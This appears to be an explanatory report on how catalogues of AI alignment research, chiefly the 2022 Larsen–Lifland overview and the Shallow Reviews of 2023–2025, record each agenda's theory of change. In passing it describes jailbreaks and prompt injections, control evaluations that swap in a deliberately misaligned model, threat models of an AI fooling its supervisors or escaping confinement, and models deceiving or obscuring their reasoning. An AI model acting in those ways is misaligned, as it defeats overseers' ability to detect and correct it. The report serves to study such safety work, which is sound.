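# What catalogues of AI alignment research record about each agenda's theory of change

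## What a theory of change is, and who writes it down

AI alignment research is technical work on getting AI systems to do what people want. It makes up much of technical AI safety, the wider effort to prevent AI systems from having large unintended effects on the world. Researchers in companies, universities, charities and government institutes work on projects ranging from theorems about idealised agents to filters for chatbots. Readers of a paper often cannot tell how its result would make anyone safer. Since 2022, several writers have compiled lists of this research, and many of the lists have a space to explain this, usually under the heading "theory of change".

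A theory of change is an account of how a piece of work should lead, step by step, to a desired outcome. The phrase comes from the evaluation of social programmes, where Carol Weiss popularised it in 1995. According to the European Commission's *Theory-Based Evaluation*, a guide for evaluators, Weiss thought that complex programmes were hard to assess because the people behind them seldom spelled out their assumptions. They had activities and a distant goal, but said little about the changes needed in between. She proposed writing down these "mini-steps" and the assumptions that connect them.

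The Commission gives the example of a campaign against smoking. The planners start with the long-term aim of ending inequalities in smoking rates and work backwards. By the end of the programme, the gap between the most and least deprived areas should have narrowed. For that to happen, access to stop-smoking services has to become more equal, which requires particular ways of reaching groups such as pregnant women or middle-aged men. Finally, the planners identify the staff and money they can realistically get. If the gap does not narrow, they can go back along the chain and look for the step that failed.

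Unlike such a campaign, safety research succeeds when something does not happen. According to UK Aid Connect's *Developing a Theory of Change*, guidance from a British government aid programme, the theory in this case has to explain how the intervention will resist or deflect a pressure, and the comparison is with what would otherwise have happened. Under the same guidance, planners should also set out the evidence for each assumption or admit that they have none.

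The World Bank's *Evaluation of International Development Interventions* distinguishes programmes that fail because staff never delivered what they planned from those that fail because what they delivered made no difference. It therefore separates a "theory of action", which covers the steps up to delivery, from a "theory of impact", which covers the steps from delivery to outcomes. Alignment researchers mostly ignore this distinction and use "theory of impact" and "theory of change" interchangeably to cover both sets of steps.

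For a line of research, a complete theory of change answers five questions:

- What does the work produce (a tool, a measurement, a proof)?
- Who uses the product?
- What do they do with it?
- Which harm becomes less likely or less severe as a result?
- What must be true for all this to work?

Research changes nothing outside itself until somebody uses the results. Researchers can easily skip the question about users because they tend to think of the paper as the end of the job. BetterEvaluation's *Describe the theory of change*, a guide for people who commission evaluations, treats research as a case where one organisation supports the work and others have to take up the results.

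### Agendas, catalogues and entries

Most of the lists describe agendas, which are lines of research that span several papers, and often several groups, with a shared aim, method or leadership. The boundaries are loose. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) describes the relation between agendas, papers and organisations as "messy" and many-to-many, and gives two extremes of coherence. Anthropic's work on circuits, which tries to trace the computations inside a neural network, is very coherent. "Iterative alignment", the everyday tuning of models at most AI companies, is enormous and has no leader, and the people who do it may not think of it as an agenda.

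A catalogue is a published list that describes many agendas under the same headings, and an entry is its description of one agenda, group or person. The longest-running catalogue is the Shallow Review, which Gavin Leech and co-authors published in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The 2025 edition is both a long post and a website with separate pages for the agendas.

### A worked example: safeguards

One of those web pages, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* (2025), covers defences that operate while a model is in use. They include classifiers (programs that sort requests or answers into harmful and harmless), monitors, and procedures for responding quickly to new kinds of attack. They target attacks such as jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into doing what it was trained to refuse) and prompt injections (instructions an attacker hides in material the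 model will read).

The compilers state the theory of change in one sentence. Their idea is that "we" put "a bunch of scalable and hardened things on top of an unsafe model", and that these layers then stop familiar and unfamiliar attacks, reveal misuse and keep the model from doing harm, whatever its own weaknesses. They also give a summary, the type of work (engineering), an estimate of its size (the equivalent of 100 or more full-time staff), fifteen names and five papers.

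The product is clear enough from the papers. One presents classifiers that testers attacked for thousands of hours, and another describes a way to counter new jailbreaks using a few examples.

The compilers identify the product's user only as "we". This probably means the companies that run the models, since Arb Research notes in the post that most of the big laboratories fund the work. A finding by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) in *International AI Safety Report 2025* fits this reading, as three leading developers had recently applied enhanced safeguards. The compilers' verbs suggest that the companies run the layers on live traffic, block what the classifiers flag and watch for misuse. The compilers don't specify who reads the monitors' alerts or what happens to a suspicious user.

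It is not entirely clear which harm safeguards are meant to prevent. Judging by their titles, four of the five papers concern jailbreaks, prompt injections or content moderation, so the adversary seems to be a person. But the Shallow Review also assigns agendas to "orthodox problems", a list of core alignment problems adapted from the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple. For safeguards, the compilers chose two problems in which the adversary is the AI itself: a superintelligence that fools its human supervisors, and a confined system that smuggles itself out. A filter that blocks a person's clever prompt may be useless against a model that understands the filter better than its designers do.

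Most of the conditions are missing. The words "even if the core model has vulnerabilities" mean that the approach does not require a core model free of vulnerabilities. It does seem to need several other conditions that are not stated: the company must keep the layers switched on for everyone, nobody may steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) and run it without the layers, and attackers who study the layers must fail to get past all of them at once. The only critique in the post's entry concerns the last condition. It is a paper whose title describes an attack that bypasses defences based on a model's internal states.

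The Shallow Review also gives many agendas a "target case", which is the difficulty of alignment they are aimed at. At the optimistic end, a model's written reasoning is trustworthy and deception does not appear without practice. In the worst case, power-seeking is widespread and systems coordinate in ways that people cannot follow. The review labels safeguards "average case". These labels describe the conditions an agenda is meant for only in very general terms, and the compilers call them a best guess.

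### What other entries supply

Entries for other agendas differ in which parts of the theory of change they specify. For evaluations, which test what a trained model can do or tends to do, Arb Research names the users. It writes that the tests let leading laboratories and regulators know which security measures are already necessary. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) is less specific about a group that studies small, simplified networks, partly for what they can teach biologists. That group's theory of change ends when "someone else uses this work to do something safety related", which includes a product but doesn't specify the user or the harm.

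Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer, in order to catch misbehaviour before it takes effect. Its entry in the 2025 post is unusual because the compilers state what the method depends on. The written reasoning has to reflect how the model actually reached its answer, and it must not become disguised when developers train the model harder. If either condition fails, the text the monitor reads has little to do with the danger. A researcher who wanted to test the theory of change could start with these two conditions.

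In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human or a weaker AI judge, in the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one. The 2025 post mentions debate in connection with "asymptotic guarantees", an agenda that aims to prove that a safety process would work if it had good enough human data, enough training time and a large enough network. The proof would assume these conditions, not show that any real system will meet them.

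Interpretability is the attempt to find out what a trained model is computing. *Pragmatic interpretability*, in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety (2025), describes researchers developing ways to monitor and control models by applying lightweight tools to concrete problems. It is fairly specific about the harm, giving hidden goals as one example, but doesn't mention who would run these monitors in practice.

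### Recorded statements and own statements

A sentence under the heading "theory of change" may come from the researchers or from whoever compiled the list. Evaluators of social programmes have long dealt with this. The World Bank notes that evaluators sometimes write the theory themselves, from documents and interviews, and sometimes with the staff. The European Commission warns that official documents often contain no explicit theory, so evaluators have to look for one. BetterEvaluation advises managers reviewing an existing theory to ask whose "mental models" it is based on.

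In this report, "recorded statement" means an alignment agenda's theory of change as printed in a catalogue, and "own statement" means the one the researchers give in their paper, post or agenda document.

Catalogue compilers usually write the theory-of-change statements themselves. Thomas and Eli (2022), in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, warn at the outset that the people they describe have not endorsed the descriptions. Their account of why Anthropic is trying to make a language model more helpful, honest and harmless begins "I think the point of this is". The Shallow Review's compilers are in a similar position, since they use only public information and call themselves non-specialists in almost all of the work.

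The 2024 edition has one statement under the heading "Theory of change (imputed)", for iterative alignment. Much of this work happens in post-training, when developers adjust a model's behaviour after its initial training. The statement is a list of assumptions, including that progress is smooth, that dangerous capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment, and that models will not deceive without having learned to. Unlike the safeguards entry, it gives only conditions and mentions no user. The compilers seem to have worked out what would have to be true for ordinary post-training to be enough. An engineer on a post-training team might believe only some of these assumptions, or might never have considered the question. The agenda has no leadership, so it is hard to see who could state a theory of change on its behalf.

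The share of catalogue entries with a theory of change could be higher or lower than the share of research groups that have written one. A completed field shows that the compilers could find or construct a route from the research to safety, but the researchers may never have written one down. The compilers may also have left the field empty even though the researchers published a route at length.

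Fuller accounts sometimes exist outside the catalogues. In their entry on the Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building organisation, Thomas and Eli refer readers to the organisation's own series of posts for a more developed theory of impact. A researcher missing from the first version of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* commented with a link to his own account of what he was working on and why.

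A catalogue's format can also change the count of entries with a stated theory of change. The 2025 post prints the statement on iterative alignment once, above a family of entries. The website repeats it in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inference-time* (2025), the entry on steering, which means changing a model's internal representations without altering its weights. The post has no separate statement for steering, so steering would be counted from the website but not from the post.

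The quality of a theory of change is hard to judge from a catalogue entry for the same reason. The entry may be a vague summary of a careful argument, or it may be neater than anything the researchers wrote.

### The kinds of record

Four kinds of record contain information about how alignment research is meant to reduce risk: annual catalogues, overviews by individual writers, maps or priority lists that sort the field by problem, and surveys of researchers.

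| Kind of record | Who supplies the theory of change | What unit the record describes |
|---|---|---|
| Overviews by individuals, such as that of Thomas and Eli | The author, from reading and conversation | A group or a single researcher |
| Annual catalogues, such as the Shallow Review | The compilers, with some corrections from researchers | An agenda |
| Maps and priority lists | The authors, for a whole area of work if at all | A problem or a research area |
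| Surveys of researchers | The respondents, within the limits of the questions | One person's answers |

The difference in units makes the records hard to compare. In the summary table of the 2022 overview, Anthropic is a single row that covers interpretability, work on helpful and harmless models, and the use of language models to speed up alignment research. In the Shallow Review, Anthropic's researchers appear under many agendas, alongside people from rival laboratories and universities. A statement about Anthropic and a statement about interpretability can therefore disagree even if both are accurate, because an organisation's reasons for doing a kind of research may differ from those of other people in the same agenda.

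## Overviews written by individual researchers up to 2022

Before 2023, anyone who wanted to know what alignment researchers were working on, and why, relied mostly on overviews that one or two people had compiled from their own reading and conversations. These overviews divided the field in different ways, which affected how much they recorded about impact.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, compared plans for building a safe system with the machine-learning methods of the time. He judged each plan on four criteria. Outer alignment is whether developers train the system on an objective that people want, and inner alignment is whether the trained system pursues that objective. Training competitiveness is whether a developer could build the system without falling far behind less careful rivals. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished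 system would be good enough at the jobs people want advanced AI for. All four are conditions for a plan to work, and such conditions are only one part of a theory of change.

*My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape* (Nanda, 2021) sorts research into five types by motive. The first addresses a particular threat, and the second follows a plan for building safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks). The third is work that seems useful in many possible futures, such as interpretability. The fourth is "deconfusion", which means clarifying basic concepts, and the fifth is building the field. Nanda gives reasons for each type as a whole. He admits that this fits the third type badly, since researchers there may agree on what to do next while having very different motives.

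A two-part introduction for newcomers, published in September 2022, reused Nanda's types and added AI governance as a sixth. It set out to explain the theory of change behind the major organisations' work, but mostly did so for each type rather than each organisation. Its short profiles of individual organisations cover what each one does and how it is set up, with little on how the work would reduce risk.

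Larks, a pseudonymous writer, compiled a yearly *Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* for donors. Donors need to know which organisation would do the most good with more money, which depends on each organisation's budget as well as its research.

### The overview of August 2022

Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland organised their overview by group and person. They thought that no good source explained who was doing what in technical alignment and why, so they spent about 75 hours writing one. Larsen wrote roughly 85 per cent of it while taking part in SERI MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers. They expected to get some things wrong and hoped that readers would correct them.

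Larsen and Lifland had ties to some of the people they described. Larsen's mentor on the programme was John Wentworth, whose project has its own entry, and Lifland had worked at Ought, an organisation that was building an AI research assistant. Their opinions, which they give in separate paragraphs, depend partly on when they expected AGI. Larsen, whose median estimate was about ten years, doubted that some of the mathematical work would connect with real systems in time. Lifland's median was 25 to 30 years, and he thought this probably explained why he was more positive than Larsen about one group's work on research methods.

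A table near the top of the post has 24 rows and four columns, which give the approach, the problem it focuses on, a summary of current work, and its scale. The table lists "Inner alignment (?)" as the problem for Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory. It summarises the work as interpretability and adversarial training, in which researchers look for inputs that make a model fail and train it on them, and gives the scale as 12 to 15 research staff. The question mark means that the authors were unsure. They also put question marks beside the problems they assigned to Anthropic and to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford.

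The table has no column for "why". It covers the product of the work and, loosely, the harm, but not the users or the conditions. Any information about those is in the prose below the table. The prose has 24 headings, but five cover several lines of work, so there are 35 entries in total. Only six entries have a paragraph labelled "Motivation".

### How many entries contain a route to lower risk

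An entry contains a route if its description names something the work should produce and includes at least one later step from that product to a safer AI system or a lower risk. The step can be brief or speculative. The authors' opinions do not count, because they assess the work rather than explain why people do it.

By this rule, 15 of the 35 entries contain a route. Another 13 mention a benefit, such as more interpretable models or more people working on safety, but do not connect it to safer AI. The other seven contain only a problem or topic and a method.

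| What the description contains | Entries | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| A product and a later step towards safer AI | 15 | Aligned AI; Alignment Research Center (latent knowledge, power-seeking tests); brain-like AGI safety; Center for Human-Compatible AI; Conjecture (simulacra theory); Encultured; externalised reasoning oversight; Machine Intelligence Research Institute (deception, infra-Bayesianism); OpenAI; Ought; Redwood Research (adversarial training); selection theorems; Team Shard |
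| A benefit that stops short of safer AI | 13 | Anthropic (language-model alignment, interpretability, scaling laws); Center for AI Safety; Conjecture (epistemology, interpretability, Refine); Fund for Alignment Research; Machine Intelligence Research Institute (communication, Visible Thoughts); Redwood Research (interpretability); Sam Bowman; Truthful AI |
| Only a problem or topic and a method | 7 | Center on Long-Term Risk; David Krueger; DeepMind; Dylan Hadfield-Menell; FHI; Machine Intelligence Research Institute (agent foundations); Jacob Steinhardt |

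Several of these were hard to decide. One is Wentworth's project, selection theorems, which tries to work out what kinds of agent tend to emerge under pressures such as evolution or training. Larsen summarises the plan in four steps. The first two are to clear up confusions about agency and to build an AI that learns human values correctly. The third is an ellipsis and the fourth is "profit!". The second step is enough to meet the rule, but a strict reader might disagree.

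Encultured was making an online video game to test whether an AI would behave well among human players. The description includes a harm (developers racing each other and cutting corners) and a product that would make failures visible, but not what the racing developers would do when they saw a failure. A stricter reader could also exclude Aligned AI, and a more generous one could include Truthful AI, Visible Thoughts and Anthropic's scaling laws, which would put the total between 12 and 18.

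The share with a route also depends on whether headings or separate entries are counted. Thirteen of the 24 headings (54 per cent) have at least one entry with a route, compared with 43 per cent of the separate entries. The second figure is lower because the larger organisations have several projects each, and Larsen could often explain only one or two of them.

Only three of the six entries with a "Motivation" label describe a route from the research to safer AI. Among the other three, the motivation for Anthropic's interpretability work ends with the hope of finding better abstractions for describing neural networks.

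The only description that contains the words "theory of change" also fails the test. Thomas and Eli copied it from a comment by Adam Gleave, a board member of the Fund for Alignment Research (FAR). Gleave explains that many promising ideas belong to single researchers or tiny teams without the support to expand. FAR would lend them engineers and then invest more in the ideas that worked. This is a reasonable account of how to get more research agendas started, but it covers nothing beyond that. Evaluators of development programmes would probably call most of it a theory of action.

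Five of the 15 routes depend on AI systems helping with alignment research: those of the Alignment Research Center's latent-knowledge project, Conjecture's simulacra theory, OpenAI, Ought and Team Shard. They seem to need a period when AI is capable enough to help researchers but not yet too dangerous to use. Only the Conjecture description includes this condition, as a hope that there will be "some window". Larsen raises it for OpenAI in his opinion of the plan, objecting that it relies on AI improving very slowly.

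### A full entry and a thin one

The entry on the Alignment Research Center's main project is among the most complete. Paul Christiano's group wanted to solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, in which one model, the predictor, forecasts what will happen in the world and acts on its forecasts. The researchers want a second model, the reporter, to report what is true according to the predictor. If they train the reporter on people's answers, it may instead learn to report what a person would think is true, which doesn't help when the person is mistaken.

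As Larsen understands it, Christiano wanted a minimal AI that could help with safety research, and preventing deception was essential to this. A working reporter could "find deceptive/misaligned thoughts in the predictor", and developers could then train the model away from those thoughts or stop training. Larsen also includes the assumption that each training step changes a network only slightly, so a system that starts to go wrong should still be only slightly wrong when the developers catch it. In his opinion paragraph, he criticizes the idea of training the model away from the thoughts the reporter finds, because this could push the predictor towards thoughts that the reporter misses.

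Larsen clearly describes the experiments of David Krueger, who ran a laboratory at Cambridge, but says almost nothing about their purpose. In one experiment, the researchers trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese in a maze, always with the cheese in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. It had learned the wrong goal, and nobody could have seen this from its behaviour in training. Larsen writes of Krueger, "I'm not sure what his motivation is", and guesses that these directions were Krueger's best starts on the alignment problem. A reader could suppose that small examples like this one would let researchers test remedies, but Krueger may have had a different theory of change.

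This contrast probably reflects what Larsen knew more than how carefully the two groups had thought about impact. Larsen and Eli Lifland warn that the length of a summary depends on how well they knew the approach, and that they were not very familiar with academic alignment work. None of their four entries on individual professors gives a theory of change. In the entry on Sam Bowman, who ran a laboratory at New York University, Larsen says he does not understand the research well enough to comment.

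Some parts of a theory of change appear only in the opinions. Lifland, for example, breaks down half of Ought's case into three conditions. Ought wanted developers to supervise the process by which an AI reaches an answer instead of rewarding only the outcome. For this to matter, such systems would have to compete with ordinary ones (he gives this 10 per cent), they would have to be substantially safer (3 per cent if the first condition holds), and Ought would have to build AGI or strongly influence whoever did (1 per cent if the first two hold). The product is

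0.10 × 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.00003, or 0.003 per cent.

Lifland calls these figures off the cuff and adds that even such a small chance might be worthwhile given the stakes. A commenter pointed out that the third condition applies to nearly all alignment research, since researchers at a large company also have to persuade their colleagues to adopt their findings. The descriptions of other groups rarely mention this condition, so Ought may look worse than those groups partly because Lifland, a former employee, knew its argument well enough to break it into parts.

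### Corrections from the people described

The people described in the overview corrected it, as Thomas and Eli had hoped. The two made changes until at least 9 October 2022, but most of the corrections they mention concern what a group was doing rather than why.

Rohin Shah of DeepMind listed many projects and explained that the company's safety teams had no single agenda. The entry now lists much more work but still has no explanation of how any of it would reduce risk. Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to prevent futures with extreme suffering, pointed out that the center also worked on forecasting, malevolent actors, and coordination between more familiar kinds of AI systems. Larsen and Lifland added this to the prose, but their table still lists only "Foundational game theory research".

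One correction did concern the purpose of the work. Truthful AI was a project to develop standards, institutions and training methods that would stop AI systems from telling falsehoods. Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of its leaders, explained that it was meant to make society better at dealing with hard problems, including alignment, and not to solve the hard part of alignment itself. Larsen remained confused about how the project would achieve that aim.

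Krueger complained in the comments that academic groups were missing, and the final version has entries for him and three other professors he named. The discussion that followed shows why these entries are so thin. One commenter thought safety researchers should be able to work out for themselves how published papers are relevant to existential risk. Someone who appears to be Larsen replied that he had just spent two hours trying, and that he could summarise the work quickly but found the motives hard to identify.

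Another commenter thought readers should judge research by its technical content rather than its motives, because some work that matters for existential risk comes from people with other aims and can be more relevant than work done in the name of safety. If this is right, some blanks in the record are accurate, because the researcher never had a theory of change for reducing that risk. Nobody can tell these apart from the blanks left because the compilers didn't know enough.

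### Why the 2022 count is a weak baseline

The count depends on which groups are included. Comments on the first version show that at least six of the 35 entries were missing from it: the four professors, FHI and FAR. None of the six contains a route, so adding them in response to readers lowered the share of entries with one from 52 per cent (15 of 29) to 43 per cent (15 of 35).

Leech and co-authors complained in *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023) that existing maps were mostly too old to be useful. Their own review is hard to compare with earlier overviews, partly because it lists agendas rather than groups. If a larger share of its entries gave a route to impact, researchers might have become more explicit about impact, or agendas might be easier to justify in a sentence than organisations.

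Larsen and Lifland's overview is better evidence of what an outsider could find out in 2022. They were well connected, set out to record the "why", and had help from some of the groups, but they recorded a theory of change for fewer than half of the lines of work they described.

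## How the annual Shallow Reviews are compiled

Gavin Leech started the Shallow Review in 2023 because he thought the field had "no common knowledge of what everyone is doing and why". He wrote in *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* that the active agendas had changed completely in the five years since he got into alignment. Larsen and Lifland had labelled the motivation of only six of the 35 lines of work in their overview. Leech made "theory of change" a standard heading, and he and his co-authors kept it in 2024 and 2025, though they changed much of the rest of the procedure between editions.

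### Finding the work

Leech wrote the first edition without funding. He included any agenda he had heard of that at least one person had recently been working on. He warned that the list was probably a couple of months behind because he didn't go to parties. He did not look for relevant work that academics and ordinary laboratories don't describe as alignment. The finished list had about 200 links.

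One reader objected that this approach favoured projects already familiar on LessWrong, the forum where Leech posted the review. They cited 16 academic projects with US National Science Foundation grants for safe learning systems. Someone who seems to be Leech replied that only one of the researchers, Sharon Li, appeared to be doing anything relevant to AGI. The next edition included an entry on the grant programme that named two people, one of them Li.

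*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* started from the 2023 list. Its compilers moved agendas with no public output in 2024 to a separate list and put those they knew to be inactive in a "Graveyard". To find new agendas, they searched machine-learning conferences and arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review. They also collected every post on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers, and reviewed the top 100 by readers' votes and novelty. They included what seemed relevant to them, writing that the "inclusion criterion is vibes". This edition had about 300 links.

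The search for the 2025 edition was much more systematic. It covered the year to 30 November 2025, with a few exceptions, and Arb Research lists these sources:

- arXiv papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract
- all papers by about 120 AI safety researchers
- all Alignment Forum posts, and all LessWrong posts filed under AI
- lists of links that four other writers keep
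- conference and workshop pages, and a year of less systematic reading on Twitter

The compilers included "steerability" because some academics use it instead of "alignment". They also had to remove papers about indexing sequences, where "alignment" has an unrelated meaning. They may still have missed researchers who use none of the three terms, don't post on the two forums and are not among the 120.

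This search produced more than 3,000 links, and the compilers kept about 800. The methods section also gives slightly different figures, with "2000+" links in the raw scrape and about 700 in the final total.

Arb Research attributes the increase from 300 links to 800 both to a more thorough search and to the growth of the field, which it estimates at around 20 per cent a year. If the number of relevant papers and posts had grown at that rate, 300 links would have become 360. Most of the increase therefore probably comes from the more thorough search, and the link counts are a poor measure of how much safety research grew.

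### Grouping the work into agendas

Leech first planned to cover only technical alignment. People told him that this would exclude most of the work, including evaluations and much of interpretability, so he widened the scope to technical AGI safety. He put each piece of work in one cluster and did not distinguish between big company teams, lone researchers and loose networks.

Some of the boundaries between agendas changed after publication. In the comments, a reader suggested adding an agenda that surrounds an untrusted model with filters, classifiers and human checks to make an attempted takeover less likely to succeed. The first edition already had an entry on Redwood Research's "control evaluations", which test such defences by secretly swapping in a deliberately misaligned model. A commenter from Redwood considered the tests and the defences parts of one method. Leech kept two entries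 but noted that Redwood had conceived them as the same initiative. Anyone counting theories of change would therefore find two, although Redwood might have given only one.

In 2024 the compilers called the agenda "an odd unit" and acknowledged that it leaves out exploratory research, or "anything which doesn't have a manifesto". This omission probably raises the share of entries with a theory of change, because a group that has written a manifesto has usually explained its aims. They also noticed that much of the most interesting work had ended up under "miscellaneous", which they took as a sign that their categories were wrong, or that a tree of categories was the wrong structure.

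The 2025 Shallow Review kept the tree structure but let people and papers appear in several places. The team drafted categories from the previous year's list, their own knowledge and the first papers they had collected. They then divided about 70 agendas among themselves, and split or merged many of them as they worked. They describe the categories as specific to 2025 and expect to change them again.

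### Filling in an entry

The headings in an entry also changed, mostly between 2023 and 2024.

| Heading | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theory of change | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Related entries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Some of the people involved | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Estimated full-time staff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outputs from the year | Yes | Yes | Yes |
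| Critiques | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Funders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amount of money | Yes, as "resources" | Yes, if publicly announced | No |
| Yudkowsky's operational criteria | Yes, but not scored | No | No |
| Orthodox problems | No | Yes | Yes |
| Target case | No | Yes | Yes |
| Broad approach | No | Yes | Yes |

Not every entry has every heading. The operational criteria come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, and concern how far others could trust an organisation with dangerous AI, such as whether it has trustworthy leaders, good security and a commitment to the common good. Leech put a question mark against all of them to remind readers that "we often know little about each other". The compilers removed the criteria in 2024 because they felt they had made that point and the line was clutter.

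The simplest of the three headings they added that year, "broad approach", classifies work as engineering, the study of a model's behaviour, the study of its internal algorithms, or mathematics and philosophy. The orthodox problems can also work as an index. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists the number of agendas for each problem, which ranges from 29 to none.

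The staff and money figures are rough. For the everyday tuning of models at AI companies, the estimates are about 1,000 full-time staff in 2023, more than 1,000 in 2024 and more than 500 "in some sense" in 2025. Half the staff are unlikely to have left between 2024 and 2025. In 2023, Leech listed Redwood's entire $5.3 million budget under two different agendas, so adding up the funding figures would count it twice.

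The compilers also fill in the "theory of change" heading, sometimes in very casual wording. In an appendix to the 2023 edition, Leech describes the idea of using brain data to produce better training labels for AI, and writes "as you'd guess" under "theory of change". In other entries he quotes the group. The quoted statement for Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, lists the organisation's activities: research on interpretability and evaluations, audits of real models, and technical support for policymakers.

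For everyday tuning, the compilers had to supply the reasoning themselves. The 2023 entry lists "imputed assumptions" and gives a separate theory of change marked "steelman", meaning the strongest version of a position that someone else could construct. According to the steelman, developers can notice and correct a model that over-optimises its training objective, which might reduce the risk that it generalises badly. In 2024 the compilers dropped the steelman and printed the assumptions as the "imputed" theory of change. The 2025 post puts nearly the same list in quotation marks under "general theory of change", so a reader who starts there could easily take it for something researchers had said.

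Inoculation prompting, like steering, inherits this list on the website. In inoculation prompting, developers ask a model to misbehave mildly during training so that it does not learn to be bad in general. The summary in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inoculation prompting* (2025) includes both the method and the failure it is meant to prevent, so it is closer to a theory of change than the inherited list beneath it, which doesn't mention prompts.

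The sources for the statements also changed. Leech based his entries on public documents "or private correspondence where possible", so a 2023 statement may contain something a researcher told him. In 2024 and 2025 the compilers used only public information. Any reasoning that researchers explained only in internal documents or conversation would therefore be absent from the later editions unless a reviewer mentioned it.

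The compilers spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two in 2025. Larsen and Lifland spent 75 hours on 35 entries, or a little over two hours each. The workload varies greatly between entries. The 2025 entry on red-teaming, in which researchers attack models to find their weaknesses, lists 57 outputs, so two hours would allow about two minutes for each. A commenter on the 2023 edition who had written three detailed assessments of other people's agendas said that each had taken him something like 100 hours, just to state clearly why he disagreed.

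### Who checks the entries

Leech thanked 26 people for comments on the 2023 edition. Many of them, such as Neel Nanda and Steve Byrnes, were researchers whose work he had described. He estimated that the post still contained more than ten inaccurate claims and wrote that no one, including the compilers, had read all the material.

In 2024 the compilers asked "some reviewers" to comment on the draft and thanked 14 people for their comments. A few objections became footnotes. For example, the entry on Nora Ammann's project suggests a broader goal than the one she describes in a footnote, which is to specify which states of the world are unsafe. She explained that this is less ambitious than specifying what people prefer.

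The compilers also made corrections after publication. One researcher, who works on the foundations of agency, told them that his agenda was "definitely not worst-case" and did not belong under the problem they had chosen, so they changed the entry. They restored Byrnes's agenda, which they had left out, after he commented.

The 2025 review process was larger. The compilers asked ten friends in AI safety to review a draft of about 80 pages. After editing it, they asked 50 technical researchers for a quick review focused on their own areas. They thank 34 people by name, but some of them helped in other ways, such as suggesting papers. They don't say how many researchers replied, or how many looked at the theories of change rather than the lists of papers.

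Readers have suggested other ways to compile the reviews. In 2023, one proposed a community wiki where researchers could provide "endorsed representations of their own work". Another suggested encouraging researchers to write agendas of one to five pages, then collecting them. A reader of the 2024 edition suggested a public repository where researchers could propose changes to their own entries. The 2025 compilers published their data and code in a repository, but they still write the entries themselves.

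### What the compilers used language models for

Arb Research says it gave language models one simple task at a time in 2025 and watched the results closely. After collecting about 300 links by hand, the compilers decided to automate some of the work. Models helped them crawl websites, extract details such as titles and authors, discard irrelevant links, provisionally assign the rest to agendas, and format the final text.

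After the models had filtered the list, the compilers reclassified the links by hand because the models left out relevant material in systematic ways. The filter was deliberately cautious, but a paper it wrongly discarded may never have reached a human reader unless someone added it separately. The compilers also tried having a model build the categories from the papers, but were not satisfied with the results.

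In a comment on the post, Arb Research states that "the review was written entirely by us". This is hard to reconcile with AE Studio's complaint that its entry gave three of the company's papers invented titles and linked to a placeholder instead of a real critique. At least some model output seems to have reached the published text unchecked. Arb Research's incomplete list of the tasks it gave to models does not include writing theories of change. Any that a model did draft would be even further removed from the researchers' own reasoning.

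### Changes that affect comparisons with 2025

In the 2023 and 2024 reviews, the two largest groups of empirical work were "understand existing models" and "control the thing". In 2025 the compilers replaced these with black-box safety, which covers work on a model's inputs and outputs, and white-box safety, which covers work on its internal computations.

Each of the old categories was an aim, so it gave readers a small part of an agenda's theory of change. The new categories describe only the method. However, the old ones could also mislead, because much interpretability research, which the compilers had put under "understand", was meant to help people align or control models, as they pointed out in 2024.

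They also made the agendas "less charisma-based", grouping them more by type of solution than by leading figures. The 2023 review, for instance, had an entry called "Anthropic: externalised reasoning oversight", about training models to write out their real reasoning so that people can check it. In 2024 the compilers listed it among the agendas without public outputs. In 2025 the closely related practice of chain-of-thought monitoring had its own entry, named after the method. Someone who matched entries by name would conclude that the first agenda had disappeared and that the second was new.

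The 2025 review also includes profiles of AI companies. They cover each company's legal structure, safety teams, risk framework and investors, but have the heading "public alignment agenda" instead of a theory of change. For OpenAI the compilers wrote "None", and for Anthropic they linked to several documents, one of which they call "an old vague view". Two years earlier, Leech had used a long quotation from Anthropic as the company's theory of change. In it, Anthropic said, among other things, that even modest success in interpretability would help it detect risks "before they become disasters". The 2025 profile replaces this quotation with links, so a count of completed fields would show a loss even though readers can still find out what Anthropic thinks.

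Evaluations now have a top-level section because there are so many of them. In 2023 they were part of "understand existing models", and the main entry covered tests for all kinds of capability and misalignment. By 2025 there were separate entries for narrower subjects such as self-replication, each with its own theory of change. The increase in entries therefore doesn't necessarily mean that more researchers have explained how evaluations reduce risk. The compilers also added sections on better training data, systems with many agents, and the written specifications that developers give their models.

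### What the reviews leave out

Arb Research says that it tries to include early and hard-to-explain work but generally fails, and mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that researchers can already write a paper on. It focuses on papers and blog posts, and ignores most of what circulates in private documents and chat groups. It also says that its coverage of critiques is probably poor. It searched for them through citations and links but found few technical ones, and it mostly excluded arguments on social networks.

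All three editions leave out policy work. Leech excluded it in 2023 because he thought it got attention anyway. The 2025 edition also excludes strategy, misuse, standards, legislation and secure data centres, though not strictly, since its entry on safeguards covers defences against misuse.

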